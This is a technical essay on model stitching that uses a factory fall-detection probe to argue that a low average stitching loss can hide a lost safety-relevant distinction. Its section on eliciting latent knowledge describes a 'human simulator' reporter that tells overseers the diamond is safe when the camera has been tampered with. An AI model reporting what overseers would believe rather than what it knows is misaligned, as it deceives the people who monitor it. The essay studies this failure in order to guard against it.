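# Low stitching loss and the preservation of goal-relevant distinctions between neural networks

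## Joining two networks, and what a good fit is taken to show

Model stitching joins the early layers of one trained neural network to the late layers of another. A researcher fits a small function between them to turn the first network's internal signals into inputs the second can use. When the joined network performs about as well as the originals, researchers have often concluded that the two networks represent their inputs in much the same way.

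The conclusion matters in practice because engineers sometimes attach a goal, a rule or a monitor to the inside of a network. When they replace the network, they would like to move the attachment to the new one instead of rebuilding it. They might use a small function that translates between the two networks, but whether it is the right tool depends mainly on whether the good performance of a joined network shows anything about rare situations that hardly affect an average score.

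### Layers, activations and the stitching layer

A neural network computes its output in stages, called layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. In an image classifier, the first list holds the pixels and the last holds one score per class. The lists in between have no assigned meaning, but they must contain whatever information about the image the later layers use. A layer's representation is the rule that maps every possible input to that layer's activations.

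Training rewards correct outputs but does not determine what each internal activation represents, so two networks can give the same answers even when their activations do not line up at all. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) connected the early layers of one image classifier directly to the later layers of another, and the combined network misclassified more than 99% of images.

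Stitching puts a translation at the join. The network that supplies the early layers is the sender and the one that supplies the later layers is the receiver, in the wording of Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*. Let $f_{\le i}$ stand for the sender's layers up to layer $i$, and $g_{>j}$ for the receiver's layers after layer $j$. The joined network is then

$$h(x) = g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\le i}(x))\big).$$

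An input $x$ passes through the sender's early layers. The stitching layer $T$ then maps the resulting activations to the kind the receiver uses, and the receiver's later layers produce the answer. Both networks stay frozen while $T$ is trained.

In most studies $T$ is affine, meaning it multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant: $T(a) = Wa + b$. Balogh and Jelasity (2024) explain in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* that an image network applies the same matrix at every position in the image, and a transformer (the architecture behind language models) applies it to every token, or piece of the input. With 64 channels on each side, the map has 4,160 adjustable numbers, while ResNet-18, a common test network in this literature, has about 11 million.

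The map is deliberately small because a flexible enough map could learn to solve the task by itself, and the joined network would then perform well whatever the sender had learned. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) places the affine map between two uninformative extremes. Without a map, stitching fails even for two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons. If the receiver is fully retrained, stitching can succeed even when the sender is a random network. An affine map can reorder, rescale, mix and discard activations, but it cannot compute a new non-linear feature of the input.

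To check that their map was weak enough, Bansal and colleagues also stitched an untrained sender into a trained receiver. Accuracy fell sharply, most of all at later layers. Hernandez and colleagues ran the same control and found low accuracy except close to the input, where a random network has changed the image so little that a simple map can undo the change.

In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) relaxed the rule by using a small non-linear network as the map between large vision models that differ in training data and purpose. Because this map adds capacity, they also inserted an identical module into each model alone and trained it in the same way. The joined pairs still did better, so the extra accuracy did not come from the module alone. The control does not show which differences between images the map preserved.

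### Three ways to fit the map

Researchers choose $T$ by minimising an average error over a dataset, and they have used three main measures of error. Below, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data, $y$ is the correct label, and $\mathrm{CE}$ is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the predicted probabilities move away from the target.

Task loss matching fits the map so that the joined network gives the correct labels:

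$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(h(x),\, y)\big].$$

Soft label matching replaces the correct label with the receiver's own output probabilities, $g(x)$:

$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(h(x),\, g(x))\big].$$

Direct matching ignores the output. It asks that the mapped activations lie close to those the receiver itself produces on the same input:

$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert T(f_{\le i}(x)) - g_{\le j}(x)\rVert\,\big].$$

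Suppose the receiver, working alone, gives a picture of a truck a 70% probability of "truck" and 25% of "car". Task loss matching pushes the joined network towards 100% "truck", while soft label matching pushes it towards the receiver's 70% and 25%. Direct matching pulls the activations at the join towards the receiver's own, without using either set of probabilities.

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, treated the two output-based errors as versions of one method because the two gave highly correlated results. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found that the two errors can behave differently and treated them separately.

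Direct matching is the strictest of the three errors at the join, but the receiver's later layers can magnify a small mismatch. Mai and colleagues joined two vision models, SigLIP2 and DINOv2, by direct matching and reduced the distance at the join to the order of one thousandth. The distance was much larger at the receiver's final layer, especially when the join lay near the input. They got better results with a fourth error, which compares activations at that final layer.

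Their experiments also show that a poor score can be due largely to how the map was fitted. With DINOv2 as sender and SigLIP2 as receiver, joined at layer 2, task loss matching from a random start reached 25.1% accuracy on a hard image classification task. When they fitted the map first to the receiver's final activations and then to the labels, the same networks joined at the same layer reached 51.7%. A failed stitch is therefore weak evidence that two networks differ, and Csiszárik and colleagues describe the performance of any fitted stitch as a lower bound.

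A successful stitch is harder to interpret than a failed one. "Stitching loss" here means the average error of the joined network, or of the map itself, on the data used to fit or test it. Neither version includes a term for a goal or monitor that someone may later want to transfer.

### From "compatible" to "captures similar information"

Image classifiers have millions of weights, and two training runs end with quite different ones. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching layers to find out whether this difference is real or only reflects redundancy. They defined two representations $\phi$ and $\phi'$ as equivalent if some map $E$ takes one to the other on every input, $\phi'(x) \approx E\,\phi(x)$, and they wanted $E$ to be simple.

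Lenc and Vedaldi replaced the early layers of AlexNet, an early and influential image classifier, with those of other networks. On its own, AlexNet misclassified 43% of the validation images in ImageNet, a large photo collection. With layers from another network trained on ImageNet, the error was 43% when they replaced only the first convolutional layer, 46% when they replaced the layers up to the second, third or fourth, and 50% up to the fifth. With layers from a network trained on photographs of places, the error rose from 43% at the first layer to 65% at the fifth. They treated this as a test of whether different networks "capture the same visual information", and concluded that early layers are generic and interchangeable while deeper ones are more specific to their task.

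The definition covers every input, while the evidence is an error rate over a validation set. This gap matters little for questions about redundancy, but it becomes serious when particular inputs are important.

Bansal and colleagues turned stitching into a general tool. They defined the stitching penalty as the error of the joined network minus the error of the receiver alone. They contrasted a "snowflakes" picture of training, in which every successful network has its own incompatible internals, with an "Anna Karenina" picture, in which all successful networks end up alike. Their evidence favoured the second. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights could be joined at every layer with a penalty of at most about 3 percentage points. The figure was about 5 when one network was trained with labels and the other without. Early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images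 improved a receiver trained on 10,000. Bansal and colleagues wrote that separate training runs yield "essentially equivalent internal representations", and that this is what it means for two networks to be joinable at all layers.

In one of their experiments, they trained a sender only to tell animals from objects and joined it to a receiver that distinguishes ten classes. The first half of the sender's layers worked about as well as the receiver's own. Later layers did worse, as one would expect if a network gradually drops differences that its task does not need. Stitching detected the missing differences because the ten-class labels tested for them. If the only labels had been "animal" and "object", losing those differences should not have raised the stitching loss.

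Independently, in the same year, Csiszárik and colleagues framed the question functionally, asking whether network B can achieve its task using the representations of network A. They tested three convolutional architectures, two on classifying small photographs into ten classes and one on recognizing 40 attributes of celebrity faces. Stitches fitted to the output came close to the receiver's full accuracy in most places. The worst stitches, just after the first layer of one architecture, kept 80% of it. Direct matching did less well, and its accuracy collapsed at several layers.

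They were also more careful about what "similar" could mean. In one experiment they joined a network to itself with a map that initially changed nothing, then trained the map to keep accuracy high while lowering centered kernel alignment, a standard index of geometric similarity between two sets of activations. The index fell below 0.7, but accuracy hardly changed. A receiver can evidently stay accurate when given activations arranged quite differently from its own.

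Hernandez and colleagues argue most explicitly that compatibility implies shared information. They reason that if two representations can serve similar purposes, they in some sense encode similar information, and that knowing this could help to give "soft guarantees of safe, fair, or robust AI". But they were uneasy about the method because, in their results, layers that should differ fitted together too well. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) say that inferring shared information from compatibility is common in the field. They reject the inference because, in their experiments, networks that rely on different cues, such as colour and shape, stitch together without loss.

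A narrower version of the inference holds. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as functionally similar with respect to a task when they support the same predictions for that task. It derives that this is equivalent to the existence of well-performing stitches in both directions. If the task doesn't depend on whether a person is standing or lying down, two good stitches establish nothing about posture. A stitch in only one direction establishes even less, because the sender may hold information that the receiver lacks.

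### Translating a goal

The problem of moving a goal from one internal model to another is older than stitching. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal is a utility function, which gives each state in the agent's world model a number for how desirable it is. De Blanc calls this world model the agent's ontology. Suppose the agent must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal may no longer refer to anything.

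De Blanc's remedy is a map $\phi$ from the new model $O_1$ back to the old one $O_0$. If $U$ gives values to old states, then

$$U_{\text{new}} = U \circ \phi$$

gives values to new ones: take a new state, find the old state or states it corresponds to, and read off their value. The direction is easy to get wrong. The goal moves forward to the new model, and to move it one needs a map that runs backward. In de Blanc's version $\phi$ returns probabilities over old states, so the new value is an average.

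De Blanc chooses $\phi$ together with a second map in the opposite direction, so that each model can substitute for the other. Translating a state into the other model, predicting there what an action will do, and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as using the original model throughout. The two models' predictions of what the agent will sense should also agree. The procedure adds up the disagreements, measured as differences between probability distributions, and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

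In the worked example, an agent believes that a corridor has four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five cells. The best map from ten runs of the search matches each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and splits the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old inner cells, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The translated goal assigns 1 to the right end and 0 to every other cell, as hoped.

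A different goal might have carried over less cleanly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would give the new second cell a value of 1 and the new middle cell a value of about one half. The designer may or may not have intended this, and the search could not have settled the question, because the quantity it minimises depends on predictions and not on utilities. The right end carried over cleanly because the agent's sensors distinguish it from the other cells. De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc, limited to models with finitely many states and too slow for large ones.

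In later work, *natural latents* are internal variables that are guaranteed to be translatable. Two models can make identical predictions with very different internal variables, and *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which one agent can be sure that its variables are a function of the other's. The theorems allow the conditions to be met only approximately, but an engineer with two trained networks would first have to show that the variable of interest meets them.

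Fitting a stitching layer is an attempt at the same kind of translation. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted affine maps between language models. They took a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input, from a smaller model, mapped a larger model's activations into the smaller model's space, and applied the probe there without retraining it. This is the same composition as de Blanc's, with a probe in place of a utility function.

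### What it means to preserve a distinction

In the example used throughout, network A processes camera images from a factory floor. Engineers have trained a probe on its activations to flag a person lying on the floor, and the flag stops the nearby machines. The company then replaces A with a better network, B. Pictures of people lying on the floor are scarce, so the engineers don't train a new probe. Instead, they use ordinary footage to fit a map $T$ from B's activations to A's, and run the old probe on the mapped activations. B is the sender, and the probe receives the mapped activations in place of A's later layers.

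If the probe is linear, it computes a score $w \cdot a + c$ from A's activations $a$ and raises the alarm when the score is positive. Substituting the mapped activations $Mb + d$ for $a$, where $b$ now stands for B's activations, gives

$$w \cdot (Mb + d) + c = (M^{\top} w)\cdot b + (w \cdot d + c).$$

The old probe now reads B directly, with direction $M^{\top}w$ and an adjusted threshold. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use this rule for language models. They point out that a map fitted from B to A is not the inverse of one fitted from A to B, and that an inverse may not exist when the two networks differ in size. A low error in one direction does not establish a low error in the other.

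A specification is any goal, rule, probe or policy defined on one network's internal representation. Write it as a function $S$ that takes A's activations and returns a verdict, such as "alarm" or "no alarm". Let $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ be the activations of A and B on situation $x$. The specification draws a distinction between two situations $x$ and $x'$ when

$$S(a(x)) \neq S(a(x')).$$

The map preserves that distinction when both verdicts stay the same after the change of network:

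$$S(T(b(x))) = S(a(x)) \quad\text{and}\quad S(T(b(x'))) = S(a(x')).$$

Let $x$ show a worker lying beside a conveyor belt and $x'$ a pair of overalls dropped in the same place. The probe on A raises the alarm for the worker and not for the overalls, and the same must be true after the change. Requiring only that the two cases get different verdicts would be too weak, because a map that swapped the verdicts would pass. For a specification that returns a number, as a utility function does, exact equality is too strict, and one would instead require that the two values keep their order and differ by about as much as before.

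The distinction can be lost in either B or $T$, and a missed alarm looks the same in both cases. If B gives the worker and the overalls almost the same activations, no choice of $T$ can separate them, and the engineers must change B or read a different layer. If B keeps them apart but $T$ merges them because nothing in the fitting data rewarded the difference, a better $T$ or a new probe trained on B would solve the problem.

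A map can also preserve a distinction that was drawn incorrectly. If A's probe misses people who are half hidden behind pallets, a faithful map will reproduce the error. An engineer who wants the new system to be safe has to test A's probe as well as the map.

The requirement for the whole specification covers every pair of situations it is meant to tell apart, and somebody has to write down which pairs those are. Bagheri (2026), in *Neural Interoperability Protocols*, makes the related point about interchangeable network parts that a successful exchange between two particular models does not define what a third would have to satisfy. Bagheri's protocols therefore state in advance what the exchanged activations must mean and which later computations they must support. Full conformance requires the right result for every valid case, but an experiment can sample only some of those cases.

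The engineers measure stitching loss on ordinary footage from the factory floor, nearly all of which shows forklifts, shelving and people on their feet. The joined network could classify all of these correctly even if $T$ mapped the fallen worker and the dropped overalls to the same point.

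## Theory: how a small average loss can hide a lost distinction

If the map merges the fallen worker with the dropped overalls, the engineers would hope the error shows up in the stitching loss. A short calculation gives the largest effect it could have on that loss.

### What a rare case adds to an average

Suppose the distinction matters in a fraction $p$ of all cases, and the loss on a single case never exceeds $M$. The average loss splits into two parts:

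$$L = (1-p)\,L_{\text{ordinary}} + p\,L_{\text{rare}}.$$

Suppose the map erases the distinction but is otherwise unchanged. Only $L_{\text{rare}}$ changes, and it cannot exceed $M$, so the average rises by at most $pM$. For example, if one frame in 10,000 shows a person on the floor and $M = 5$, then $pM = 5/10{,}000 = 0.0005$. With cross-entropy, a loss of 5 means that the network gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.7%, which is a bad mistake. Even if the network makes that mistake on every such frame, the average rises by at most 0.0005.

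Sampling noise would hide a change of this size. If the loss on single frames has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 10,000 test frames has a standard error of 0.005, ten times the change. Cross-entropy has no upper bound, so $M$ depends on how confident the network can become. Even if the network gives the correct answer a probability of one in a billion, its loss on that frame is 20.7, and mistakes this rare add only 0.002 to the average loss.

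Because losses are never negative, the same equation implies only that $L_{\text{rare}} \le \varepsilon/p$ when the average loss is $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is 100. In this example no frame's loss can exceed 5, so the low average doesn't constrain the loss on the rare frames.

The engineers could try adding "person on the floor" to the labels. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* proves that two representations with the same information about a detailed task also have the same information about any coarser task derived from it, while the reverse can fail. An exact match on the enlarged task would therefore protect the distinction. A near match might not. A predictor that ignores the picture and always gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 for "person on the floor" has an average cross-entropy of

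$$p\ln\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1}{1-p} \approx 0.001.$$

Discarding everything the network knows about the new label therefore costs about 0.001, unless the engineers also give the label more weight.

Random test footage also rarely shows a person on the floor. The probability that 10,000 independent frames include no person on the floor is $(1 - 1/10{,}000)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-1}$, or about 37%. The engineers would need about 30,000 frames for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such frame.

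Suppose instead that they collect $n$ rare cases on purpose and the transferred probe passes all of them. If its true failure rate on such cases is $q$, the chance of this result is $(1-q)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives $q \approx 3/n$, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 rare cases, and random sampling would need about three million frames to find that many. If the probe passes 10,000 random frames, the upper limit on its failure rate over all frames is 3 in 10,000. People lie on the floor in only 1 frame in 10,000, so the probe could fail on every such frame and still be within that limit.

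Both calculations assume independent cases. Three hundred consecutive frames of one actor on one mat come closer to a single case than to 300.

### Distinctions with little variance

Direct matching has a similar weakness, which comes from differences in variance. Suppose two coordinates of A's activations matter. The first tracks how crowded the scene is and has variance 1. The second is 1 when a person is lying on the floor and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.0001. Suppose also that the two are uncorrelated and that B contains both perfectly.

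Now restrict the map to rank one, which means that all its outputs lie on a single line. If the line makes an angle $\theta$ with the first coordinate, the map can reproduce at most

$$\cos^2\theta \cdot 1 + \sin^2\theta \cdot 0.0001$$

of the total variance of 1.0001. The best choice is $\theta = 0$, which keeps the first coordinate and loses the second entirely. About 0.01% of the variance remains unexplained. An engineer would see a fit of 99.99% and a probe that never raises the alarm.

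Nobody would choose a rank-one map for a real network, but any limit on rank has the same effect when there are more coordinates than dimensions the map can carry. A limit can arise because B is narrower than A at the join, or because the engineers compress B's activations before fitting. Principal component regression, a standard method of compression, discards the directions in which the input varies least (*Envelope-Guided Regularization for Improved Prediction in High-Dimensional Multivariate Regression*, 2025).

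Ridge regression does something similar without a hard cut-off. It adds a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared size of the map's coefficients, which makes the fit more stable when data are short. For a component of the input with variance $\sigma^2$, the penalty multiplies the fitted coefficient by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the crowding coordinate keeps 99% of its size. The coordinate for a person on the floor keeps $0.0001/0.0101$, or about 1%. When someone falls, the mapped coordinate rises from roughly 0 to 0.01, which is well below the 0.5 threshold of a probe set halfway between 0 and 1.

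Controlled experiments suggest that a network can use a feature without giving it much variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two independent features of a string of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks reported both perfectly on new data. Yet *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%. How common a feature was in the training data also affected how strongly the networks represented it.

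A 5% share of the variance is much larger than 0.01%, and a full-rank map trained on enough data would preserve the feature. But the hard feature was not rare, so its low variance came from its complexity and the order in which the features were learned. A safety-relevant feature may be both complex and rare, so its share could be smaller still.

### Directions that never vary

If no frame in the fitting data shows a person on the floor, there may be a direction $v$ in B's activations along which nothing varies: $v \cdot b = k$ for every frame. Take any fitted map $T(b) = Wb + d$ and any vector $u$, and build a second map:

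$$T'(b) = (W + u v^{\top})\,b + d - k u.$$

On every fitting frame the added terms are $u(v\cdot b) - ku = 0$, so $T'$ and $T$ have the same loss. On a new frame where $v \cdot b = k + 1$, their outputs differ by $u$, which can be any vector. One map may therefore trigger A's alarm while another suppresses it, and we can't use the loss to choose between them.

Such directions must exist when activations have more dimensions than there are data points, and the least-squares solution is then not unique (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026). With 1,000 activation vectors of 4,096 numbers each, at least 3,097 directions never vary. The problem is smaller in image networks and transformers because each position or token supplies its own vector, but neighbouring positions are similar, so some directions may still hardly vary.

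The fitting method determines the parts of the map that the data don't. *Double Descent* (2024) shows that the ridge solution approaches the solution with the smallest coefficients as the penalty goes to zero. That solution gives zero weight to every direction that never varied in the data, so the map ignores new information that appears there. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a stitching layer, leaves the map's starting values in such a direction unchanged if the activations have mean zero and there is no penalty. If those starting values were random, the map's response to the first fallen worker is partly random.

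### Translating what a network knows, or predicting what people will believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) make the best-known argument about equal losses in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes camera footage and a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans would lead to a theft that the camera doesn't reveal, for instance because a thief has tampered with the camera. The predictor may represent the tampering internally, since it has to work out what the camera will show.

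To get at this knowledge, the designers train a second component, the reporter, which takes the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They can train it only on situations where people know the right answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result:

- The direct translator finds the variables in the predictor's model that correspond to the diamond's location, and converts them into the human concept.
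- The human simulator takes only the footage and the plan from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

People judge every training situation correctly, so both reporters give the same answers and have identical training loss. When tampering is good enough to fool a person, the translator reports the theft, but the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the human labels contained mistakes, the simulator would have the lower training loss, because it would reproduce them.

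An affine stitching layer is much too small to simulate human reasoning, but the same ambiguity can arise if B has already computed both quantities. Let $s$ be 1 when a person is lying on the floor, and let $r$ be 1 when the picture would look that way to someone labelling it. If $s = r$ throughout the fitting data, every mixture $\alpha s + (1-\alpha) r$ fits equally well. For a worker hidden under a tarpaulin, $s = 1$ and $r = 0$, so the mapped value is $\alpha$. If B represents both quantities at the same scale, the solution with the smallest coefficients has $\alpha = 1/2$, which is exactly the probe's threshold.

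More ordinary footage will not change $\alpha$. The engineers need cases where $s$ and $r$ differ, with labels that follow $s$, and they can stage these in the factory. Christiano and colleagues consider cases where no person knows the right label, and they discuss several ways to get better labels. A human operator could secretly tamper with the camera and then label the result. This rules out a reporter that copies an ordinary observer, but not one that copies the best conclusion anyone could reach with human concepts. AI assistants could extend human understanding, but training them to explain everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the predictor. People could adopt whatever model predicts best, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", which is de Blanc's problem again.

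They also consider choosing between the two reporters on grounds other than their answers. A penalty on complexity favours the translator only while the predictor is fairly simple. As the predictor grows, translation can become more complicated, but the simulator's complexity depends only on the human model. They find a penalty on computation time more promising, because a translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. It still fails if the human reasoning needed for the training questions takes little computation. Checking answers for consistency across situations would catch a simple simulator, but a more elaborate one could adjust its answers to pass. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* make a similar objection to proposals that select reporters for their usefulness on other tasks, which is that someone could construct a scrambled simulator that fails on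 those tasks and is still simpler and faster than the translator.

These counterexamples show that training could select a bad reporter, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they want methods that keep working for systems much more capable than people. They also say it seems plausible initially that training would find the translator, since the predictor has already done most of the computation the translator needs. Someone who accepts a method that usually works can reasonably give the counterexamples less weight. But they are then relying on training's tendency to find the translator, and the training loss is not evidence of that tendency.

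### Any ten clusters fit any ten targets

Classifiers tend to gather the activations for each class into a cluster. Let the sender's cluster centres be $c_1, \dots, c_K$, and choose any targets $t_1, \dots, t_K$ in the receiver's space. The centres are affinely independent if none of the differences $c_2 - c_1, \dots, c_K - c_1$ is a combination of the others. A linear map can take any values on such a set of vectors, so one can choose $W$ with

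$$W(c_k - c_1) = t_k - t_1 \quad\text{for every } k,$$

and set $d = t_1 - Wc_1$. Then $Wc_k + d = t_k$ for all $K$ centres. The targets could be the receiver's centres in the wrong order, with cats in the place of trucks and trucks in the place of ships.

Ten centres need only nine dimensions to be affinely independent. The layers in stitching experiments often have hundreds, so ten centres with no special arrangement will almost certainly be independent. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that training also pushes final-layer class centres towards the corners of a simplex, which are always affinely independent. The centres approach equal distances from one another, while variation within each class shrinks towards zero.

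Fitting with correct labels selects the correct order only because of the labels. The geometry of the two networks would have allowed any other order just as well, so a good fit on ten classes is weak evidence that the sender's clusters mean the same things as the receiver's. Smith and colleagues even stitched clustered random noise into trained image classifiers.

Suppose fallen workers form an eleventh cluster, absent from the fitting data. If its centre is affinely independent of the other ten, the map could send it anywhere. If it lies among them, say halfway between the centres for "person" and "clutter", an affine map must send it halfway between their images. The distinction then survives if A happens to place fallen workers in about the same position. Because variation within classes collapses, B may also have merged the worker and the overalls itself if its training labels treated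 them alike. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (2023) compares variation within and between classes at each layer, which could help the engineers choose a layer where the two are still separate.

This freedom ends when classes outnumber dimensions by more than one, which is the limit *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) gives for a perfect simplex. For example, an affine map of the plane can send three corners of a square anywhere, but the fourth must then complete a parallelogram, so no affine map can swap two neighbouring corners and leave the other two in place. Language models are often well past this limit. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens but only hundreds or thousands of dimensions, depending on its size.

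With many classes, two networks can nearly agree in their outputs and still have no good linear map between their activations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that score each label by taking the dot product of the input's activation vector and a vector for that label. If two such models give identical probabilities on every input, and their vectors span the whole space, their activations differ only by an invertible linear map. This is not guaranteed when the probabilities are only nearly identical. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, Nielsen and colleagues construct two models whose average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions) is below $\varepsilon$, but whose activations are far from linearly related.

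Nielsen and colleagues rearrange the clusters together with the label vectors, so that each input stays close to its own label but has different neighbours. Lengthening the label vectors then pushes almost all the probability onto the top label in both models. The models give the same top label but rank the wrong labels differently, and the wrong labels have too little probability to affect the average. Nielsen and colleagues also found that ordinary image classifiers with similarly good performance can have substantially dissimilar representations. They propose a different distance, built from the variances of log-probabilities, under which models that are close must have similar representations.

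### A bound on average error

Some theory points in the reassuring direction. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, prove that a stitch must perform well if the two networks' activations are well aligned. Their theorem assumes a linear map, squared error as the loss, and receiver layers that never magnify a difference in activations by more than a factor $\kappa$. Let $R$ be the receiver's own average error, and let $A$ be the average squared error left after the best linear prediction of the receiver's activations from the sender's. The best stitch then satisfies

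$$R_{\text{stitch}} \le R + \kappa^2 A + 2\kappa\sqrt{AR} = \big(\sqrt{R} + \kappa\sqrt{A}\big)^2.$$

The proof compares the joined network with the receiver. At each input, their outputs differ by at most $\kappa$ times the distance between the mapped activations and the receiver's own. Averaging the squares gives the term $\kappa^2 A$, and a standard inequality bounds the interaction between this difference and the receiver's existing errors. Insulla and colleagues express $A$ through a form of kernel alignment, which measures whether two networks represent the same inputs as similar. Their version weights each of the receiver's coordinates by its variance.

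Because of this weighting, the theorem does not guarantee that the map preserves information about a fallen worker. Suppose the map preserves everything except the coordinate for a person on the floor. Then $A = 0.0001$, and with $R = 0.04$ and $\kappa = 1$ the bound allows the error to rise from 0.04 to 0.0441. That is a good guarantee for the average, but on the frames with a fallen worker the activations are wrong by a full unit, and the output may be too. The small average only limits the error on those frames to $A/p = 0.0001/0.0001 = 1$, which is exactly the error of a map that erases the coordinate.

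Insulla and colleagues point out that the converse of the theorem does not hold, since a good stitch need not imply alignment. They also show that if the layers after the join are linear in both networks, the error of the best stitch equals the sender's best error on the task. The error of a stitch near the output can then measure how well the sender performs without measuring how similar it is to the receiver.

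Similarity indices that don't use stitching are also averages. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) study a close relative of centered kernel alignment. They cite an earlier result that this measure equals the difference between the signals that linear decoders extract from two networks, averaged over random tasks. A monitor performs one particular task, and two networks can differ on that task while agreeing on most others.

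A bound at every input would be much more useful. If the mapped activations always lie within $\delta$ of A's, a linear probe's score changes by at most $\lVert w\rVert\,\delta$, where $w$ is the probe's direction. The probe's classification therefore stays the same wherever the original score was more than $\lVert w\rVert\,\delta$ from the threshold. The engineers can check the $\delta$ bound on any frame they have by running both networks on it, but checking a finite set of frames doesn't establish the bound for frames they lack.

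### Remedies and their price

The simplest remedy is to count rare cases more heavily. If the engineers weight frames with a person on the floor so that they make up half of the total weight, erasing the distinction can raise the loss by as much as 2.5 instead of 0.0005. The variance of the second coordinate rises to 0.25, and the ridge penalty from the earlier example leaves the coordinate at 96% of its size. But weighting doesn't add evidence, so if there are only twenty such frames, a map with thousands of adjustable numbers may fit all of them and still fail on new ones.

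A second approach replaces the average with the loss of the worst group. Divide the data into groups $g$ with average losses $L_g$, and choose the map by

$$\min_T \; \max_g \; L_g(T).$$

If the worst group's loss is at most $\varepsilon$, then the rare group's loss is at most $\varepsilon$, however rare it is. If only the average loss is known to be at most $\varepsilon$, the bound on the rare group's loss is $\varepsilon/p$, where $p$ is that group's share of the data. A worst-group bound also applies to the average loss over any other mixture of the same groups, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. This is useful when the proportions in the data are arbitrary. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a medical example, in which the groups are patients who had different combinations of tests and their proportions reflect which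 tests doctors happened to order.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this objective is not enough for large networks. Such networks can fit every training example, so the loss is small in every group and the worst-group objective has little left to improve. On two of three tasks, the objective brought almost no gain on new data. It worked once they kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a strong penalty on the weights or by stopping training early. Early stopping lowered average accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points compared with ordinary training stopped at the same point. The strong penalty hurt performance on the worst group when combined with an ordinary average loss, much as the ridge penalty does in the factory example.

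A stitching layer has far fewer parameters than a whole network, so it may be less likely to fit its training data perfectly, but small groups are still hard to learn from. Sagawa and colleagues trained one bird classifier with the worst-group objective and a strong penalty. Its accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, which had 56 training examples, and 1.0 point lower for the largest group.

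The method also requires a group label for every training example, so somebody must know in advance which distinctions matter. Guarding against every distribution within some distance of the training data avoids the need to name groups, but Sagawa and colleagues warn that this can sacrifice performance on likely cases to protect against implausible ones. Even a correct list of groups covers only changes in their proportions, not changes within a group, such as fallen workers looking different after the company introduces new uniforms. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) extends the objective to uncertainty about the distribution within each group.

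Restricting the map to be orthogonal doesn't require a list of distinctions. An orthogonal map can rotate and reflect activations but cannot stretch or shrink them, so two situations stay as far apart after mapping as they were in B. The map therefore can't merge the worker and the overalls, however often they occur. It can still turn the difference between them away from the direction that A's probe measures. It can also put clusters in the wrong order, because any reordering of a simplex's corners is a rotation or a reflection.

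The stricter map also fits less well. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* compares three kinds of map across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained image models. Affine maps reproduced the other network's activations best, orthogonal maps with a single scale factor came second, and purely orthogonal maps came last.

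## Subgroup audits: rare cases that fail behind good averages

A network with a low average loss may still fail on a rare group. To find out whether it does, an auditor has to label the rare cases and score them separately. Most published audits of this kind concern ordinary classifiers or compressed networks, and only some of their lessons carry over to stitching.

### Early audits

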